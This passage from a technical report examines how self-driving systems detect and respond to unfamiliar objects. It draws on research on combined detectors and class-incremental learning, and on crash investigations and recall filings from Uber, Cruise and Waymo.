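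A third layer can interpret what a scene means. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar data, alongside a slower VLM fine-tuned for driving. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, an obstacle detector finds nothing to stop for. The VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. It could do the same for a flooded lane. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own, so the faster network still handles immediate reactions.

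The benefit of combining detectors depends on whether they miss the same objects. If two detectors have recalls of 90% and 80% and fail independently, both miss an object with probability $0.1\times0.2=0.02$, so braking when either responds gives a combined recall of 98%. Their false alarms roughly add up, so if each produces one per 100 km, together they produce about two per 100 km. Braking only when both respond causes far fewer false alarms but lowers recall to $0.9\times0.8=72\%$.

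Two detectors often don't fail independently. Suppose 8% of obstacles are so dark and low that both detectors always miss them, and that failures are independent for the rest. If the detectors' separate recalls are still 90% and 80%, their combined recall is only 91.7%, so the second detector adds less than two percentage points.

Shared sensors can cause this, since a dark object that returns no laser light is invisible to every detector that uses only that lidar. Shared features can cause it too. Yuhas and Easwaran assumed independence because they trained their novelty detector separately. They note that detectors such as ODIN, which reuse the monitored network, are closely tied to its performance. Separate training removes only part of the dependence if both networks learn from similar data.

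Running the layers in sequence can also let an error in one cause the next to fail. If Aurora's known-class layer wrongly attributes the returns from a mattress to the road, the Remainder Explainer may have nothing left to examine. A detector that processes all the sensor data in parallel avoids this problem, but it has to recognise every ordinary car and wall again, or it will flag them as unknown.

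Extra detectors also leave less computing time for object detection. Yuhas and Easwaran ran an object detector and a novelty detector together on a small embedded computer at four images per second. Their best combined design made room for the novelty detector by reducing the object detector's input from 192 to 160 pixels on each side. They found no workable combination at five images per second.

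### Turning flagged objects into new classes

In open-world learning, objects that a generic detector flags become labelled training examples for new classes. Waymo describes a similar cycle for its whole driving system, in which automated tools find cases that need improvement and label the data, and engineers test the retrained models in simulation before release.

Retraining a network only on a new class can make it lose the ability to detect the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If engineers collect images of horses and label nothing else in them, any cars in these images count as background, so the network learns to stop detecting cars.

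Schischka, Gosala and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting*, measured the effect by teaching a camera-based network seven classes one at a time, starting with cars. Their method, OMEN, protects earlier classes in two ways. Before each retraining, the old network labels the old classes in the new images, and a VLM helps reject boxes that match no visible object. OMEN also keeps 30 short recordings from earlier training, chosen to contain plenty of movement, and mixes them into the new data. The table shows average precision after the network has learned all seven classes.

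| Training | Detecting cars | Detecting all classes | Predicting the motion of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes labelled and learned together | 59.6% | 37.1% | 32.8% |
| One class at a time, without protection | 0% | 4.6% | 0% |
| One class at a time, with OMEN | 52.3% | 29.2% | 30.0% |

OMEN prevents most of the forgetting but does not match joint training. Part of the gap comes from less data, since each step used at most 300 recordings. In a larger test, the network learned 20 classes together and then six more in pairs. Its average precision in motion prediction was 31.8% for the original classes, close to the 32.6% from joint training. For the added classes, it was 20.5%, compared with 24.3% from joint training.

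Schischka and colleagues found that classes introduced later, which had fewer examples, were more prone to forgetting. This is a particular concern for rare classes such as horses, which would probably have far fewer than 300 recordings. The researchers use the VLM only to check old classes, because it may not recognise something that has just appeared on the roads.

A company that keeps all its recordings can prevent the detector from forgetting old classes by retraining it on everything. The company then has to search the old recordings for horses, or training will continue to treat them as background. Making an object a known class also changes how the car responds to it. Once the detector has a horse class, the planner may replace its general caution about unknown objects with a model of horse behaviour, which helps only if that model is good.

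### When the model outputs a path instead of objects

Some end-to-end driving models plan a path from sensor data without producing a list of objects. Nobody can directly measure such a model's recall on mattresses, but we can test whether the car avoids the mattress. Xu and colleagues therefore score models on WOD-E2E, their set of 4,021 rare driving segments, by comparing planned paths with possible paths that humans have rated.

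Many systems fall between an object list and a purely end-to-end model. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a design that divides the scene into objects but represents each one by a learned vector instead of attributes chosen by programmers. Part of a vector may indicate that an object is a fire engine, or how a pedestrian is holding their arms. An unfamiliar object also gets a vector, so the system does not have to choose between a class name and "unknown". But engineers cannot easily check what the vector represents, or whether the planner will use it sensibly.

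A driving system can detect an object and still respond unsafely. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) examined the collisions of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, in a simulator built from real recordings. The model had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of these collisions. Retraining only the planning part on 50 generated scenes, mixed with ordinary driving, reduced the collision rate from 37.5% to 19.2%.

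The other vehicles belonged to known classes, so the result does not show how often such a model misses unfamiliar objects. The study also counted a vehicle as detected if recall between 5 and 35 m was at least 50%. Some collisions it attributes to planning may therefore have involved late or intermittent detection.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested unfamiliar situations more directly. It used pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator that differed in only one respect, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or an unfamiliar obstacle in place of a familiar one. Across seven learned driving models, most of them end-to-end, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. The success rate of the VLM-based SimLingo fell by 30.6%, so language pretraining alone did not solve the problem.

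The worst failures involved roads that were completely blocked. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, correctly perceived a vehicle across the road in one scene but planned to continue at full speed. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so better detection could not have helped it, yet its combined score for driving quality and success fell by 69.5% on these routes. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the scores of the four best models fell from around 100 to zero. The lidar data showed the wall clearly, but TransFuser++ did not react to it.

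A rule-based planner that also received true object positions lost only 1.7% across the benchmark. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations, so its score shows that the routes could be completed, but not that hand-written rules generalise better.

A separate check on the planned path could catch some of these errors. For example, a class-free obstacle detector could reject any path that runs into solid lidar points, which should have been enough to avoid the printed wall. Waymo uses an independent validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Its main model also outputs objects and their attributes, partly so that this layer has something to check. But designing the validator involves the same choice between specific and generic descriptions. If it checks only for known objects, it may approve a path through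 a mattress, and if it rejects every path through an occupied cell, the car may stop for steam.

Companies disagree about how much of this structure they need. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further towards end-to-end systems, while Waymo says that purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has far more driverless experience than most of its competitors, but it also has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Neither its article nor the Axios report gives figures for the systems it rejected.

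## Crashes and recalls involving unusual objects and events

Crash investigations and recall filings describe failures on public roads, some in enough detail to tell whether the software failed to detect something, misidentified it or responded badly to it. Recalling a robotaxi usually means sending it new software, often before the company files the recall with NHTSA. A recall therefore covers every vehicle that ran the faulty software, and that can be thousands even if only one had an incident.

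### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified her from moment to moment.

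The software could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown). It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as following a lane. But it discarded those positions whenever the class changed, and it treated "other" objects as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
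| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no history. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds before the crash, it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still, and 0.3 seconds later she had moved too far for that to work.

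A tracker that kept the pedestrian's past positions regardless of how it classified her would have had time to measure her sideways movement. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

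Correct classification might not have been enough either, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. These decisions left the operator as the main safeguard, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone as the probable cause.

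Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to brake without the delay. Both changes are generic because they help with any object. The company also quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking can build up. With the new limit, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to roughly 23 mph. Uber also made a change specific to pedestrians, so the software can now expect them to cross away from a crosswalk.

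In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly from 88 m away and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it does not show whether the generic changes would have been enough if the software had not classified her correctly. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

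### Familiar things in unfamiliar positions

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collision to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, not to a failure to detect it. It says the prediction was wrong because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. A pickup normally travels in the direction it faces, and the software probably predicted that this one would too. Like the overturned lorry, the pickup belonged to a known class but was in an unusual position.

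A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake, so one unusual object can cause several collisions before anyone can intervene. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated 444 cars without publishing details of the change.

A specific model of articulated buses caused a collision in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a Cruise robotaxi correctly detected both sections of an articulated bus pulling out ahead of it, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, although the bus was slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the bus. A simple tracker without a model of articulated buses would probably have done better, because it would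 have used the measured speed of the visible rear section.

On 8 May 2026, Waymo's software made the opposite mistake to Cruise's, which had relied too long on something it could no longer see. The Waymo car was at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts that the car stopped when an officer signalled, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the same recall, explains that the software recognised the signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of view. Better recognition of buses or police officers would not have corrected either company's error.

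Cruise's second recall of 2023 followed a much more serious crash. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but could not avoid a second impact. The car's software responded differently to different kinds of collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the collision detector registered the impact but misclassified it as a side impact. As a result, the car tried to pull over, dragging the person forward, when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise found that the error could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car.

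### A pole, gates and chains

A wooden utility pole is tall, solid and still, so a class-free obstacle detector should find it easily. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into one anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
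- The perception system gave it a low "damage score".
- It was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car keep away.

The damage score appears to serve a similar purpose to Aurora's avoidance score and VOLA's vulnerability ranks. In this crash the score was wrong, and a wrong score can lead a car to hit an object it has correctly detected. The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) asks how the error got through peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car might have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the problem appeared only because the car pulled over.

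Waymo recalled 672 cars, changed how the software responds to "pole or pole-like permanent objects", and added hard road edges to the map. Both fixes are specific. The new edges protect the car only from objects that haven't moved since they were mapped, so they would not help with a fallen pole or a mattress.

The recall over gates and chains involved more collisions but is harder to interpret. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions seven collisions that NHTSA had asked about and nine more that Waymo disclosed later, none of which caused an injury. It is unclear from the filing whether the defect lay in "the manner in which the object was detected" or in the software's response. A thin chain is hard for lidar to detect at long range, but at 10 m, beams spaced 0.1° apart vertically are less than 2 cm apart, so a slow-moving car should get some returns from a chain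 2 cm thick. The software may have discarded these few points as noise, or treated the barrier as something the car could pass.

The remedy for 1,212 cars was specific to such barriers. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) describes it as improving both their detection and avoidance. NHTSA closed its wider inquiry in July 2025, citing this recall and the one over the pole. By then it had 367 reports, 109 of them about crashes and one about a crash with an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

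### A flooded road

The flooded lane, one of the four running cases, led Waymo to recall 3,791 cars in May 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected "potentially untraversable" water, slowed the car and drove it in.

This suggests that recognition is not the main difficulty with floods. The car had a specific description of the hazard and some estimate of its severity, but still took the wrong action. Waymo did not explain why. The defect applied to "higher speed roadways", where stopping in a lane is itself dangerous, so the planner may have required stronger evidence to stop. If so, it gave far too much weight to the danger of stopping relative to the danger of driving into water.

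Waymo first used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding is likely. These measures make encounters with floods rarer but do not change how the cars behave in one. NHTSA recorded the final remedy as still under development and required an amended filing. In the same month as the recall, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

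Smoke can pose a similar problem, since a car that ignores it may drive towards a fire. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports a recall by another company in July 2026.

### Closed lanes

In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes thirteen such entries on three days. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the Bay Area cars entered because they failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

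A class-free obstacle detector would be little help here, because it marks each cone as an obstacle and the gaps between them as free space, even though the row closes the lane. If the software also has to avoid another hazard, it can select the empty lane behind the cones as the safest place to go.

Most of Waymo's remedy was specific to construction zones, improving recognition of them and ranking them above other freeway hazards. The car also now slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is closer to a generic response because the car doesn't have to be sure. Waymo also used information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help.

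All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June, but Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo then tightened its operating limits, but three more cars entered a closed lane on 9 November. In a separate incident on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Patrol cars are familiar objects, but the Waymo car also had to understand what they were doing.

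California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states. It filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

### Two rules for one school bus

The Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses in 2025 had recognised the buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the error to a conflict between two specific behaviours, one for stopping at school buses with flashing lights and one for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, a car waiting behind or beside a bus could calculate that it was holding up the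 bus and drive on.

The class name was correct, and it triggered both behaviours. Each behaviour is reasonable on its own, so testing them separately might not have revealed the conflict. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in November 2025 to give priority to staying stopped. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into nearly 3,000 cars because most of the known violations had happened after the company reported the fix. Either the update did not fully resolve this conflict, or something else also caused the cars to drive on.

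### Which step failed and what changed

In the table below, "naming" includes judging properties such as how much damage an object could do, and "deciding" includes predicting how things will move.

| Case | What the software represented | What was missing or wrong | Failed step | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian with bicycle, Uber | An object with a changing class | Her earlier movement | Naming and deciding | Generic: keep the history and brake at once. Specific: expect crossing away from crosswalks |
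| Articulated bus, Cruise | Both sections of the bus | The bus was slowing | Deciding | Software update, details not published |
| Person on the ground, Cruise | A side impact | The impact was at the front | Naming | Update to collision detection, details not published |
| Towed pickup, Waymo | A vehicle | Its direction of travel | Deciding | Software update, details not published |
| Utility pole, Waymo | An object with a low damage score | How harmful a collision would be | Naming | Specific: response to poles, map edges |
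| Gates and chains, Waymo | Not stated | Not stated | Detecting or deciding | Specific: better detection and avoidance of such barriers |
| School bus, Waymo | A stopped school bus | Which rule came first | Deciding | Specific: staying stopped takes priority |
| Flooded road, Waymo | Possibly impassable water | A decision to stop | Deciding | Specific but interim: weather limits, map changes |
| Construction zones, Waymo, spring 2026 | Other freeway hazards | The closure, or its priority | Naming, deciding or both | Mostly specific: recognition and priority. Partly generic: slow down when unsure |
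| Closed lanes, Waymo, autumn 2026 | Not stated | The closure | Naming, possibly deciding | Interim: no driverless freeway trips |
| Police hand signal, Waymo | An officer's signal to stop | Memory of the signal | Deciding | Specific: update for hand signals |

The cases involving gates and chains are the only ones in which the car may have failed to detect a physical object. In most of the others, the software detected something but misjudged what it was, how it would move or what to do about it. A better obstacle detector would have made little difference in the cases involving the school bus, the flood or the police officer.

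Most of the published fixes are specific, partly because a recall has to remedy a defined defect. Violations involving school buses and closed lanes continued after the updates, while the filings and news reports describe no repeat of the collisions with the towed pickup or the utility pole. Rules that depend on the meaning of a scene may be harder to fix than the response to one kind of object. But cars often pass school buses and road works and rarely meet a pickup towed at an angle, so an incomplete fix for the pickup could go unnoticed for years.

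Stopping freeway trips is the broadest fix in the table because it avoids every freeway hazard, including those nobody has identified, but it also ends the freeway service.

### Missing causes, successes and mileage

In its six recall filings from February 2024 to July 2026, Waymo left the cause-of-defect field on NHTSA's form blank or marked it "not reported". It sometimes gave a partial explanation in the description of the defect, as with the school bus, but often did not specify whether a detector missed something or a planner ignored it. Outside engineers therefore cannot check most of the entries in the table.

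Detection failures are also the least likely to appear in such records, because cars may not log near misses with objects they never detected. This may partly explain why the table contains so few. The filings also omit successes, because companies don't have to report when a car steers around a mattress. The filings therefore cannot give a success rate for specific models or generic detectors.

Even a complete count of failures would need a suitable denominator to measure risk. NHTSA's *Investigation* notice on the school bus incidents puts Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in 2025. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the defect between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 1.2 million miles. But the risk per encounter depends on how often the cars met a stopped school bus, which is not public. About 0.08% of encounters led to a citation if the cars met one every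 1,000 miles, or 1.7% if they met one every 20,000 miles.

Recalls and crashes also depend on how many miles a fleet drives, so a company with many recalls does not necessarily have worse software than its competitors. Cruise estimated that its error with a person on the ground could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week could expect such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks, while a small test fleet might never have one. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling.
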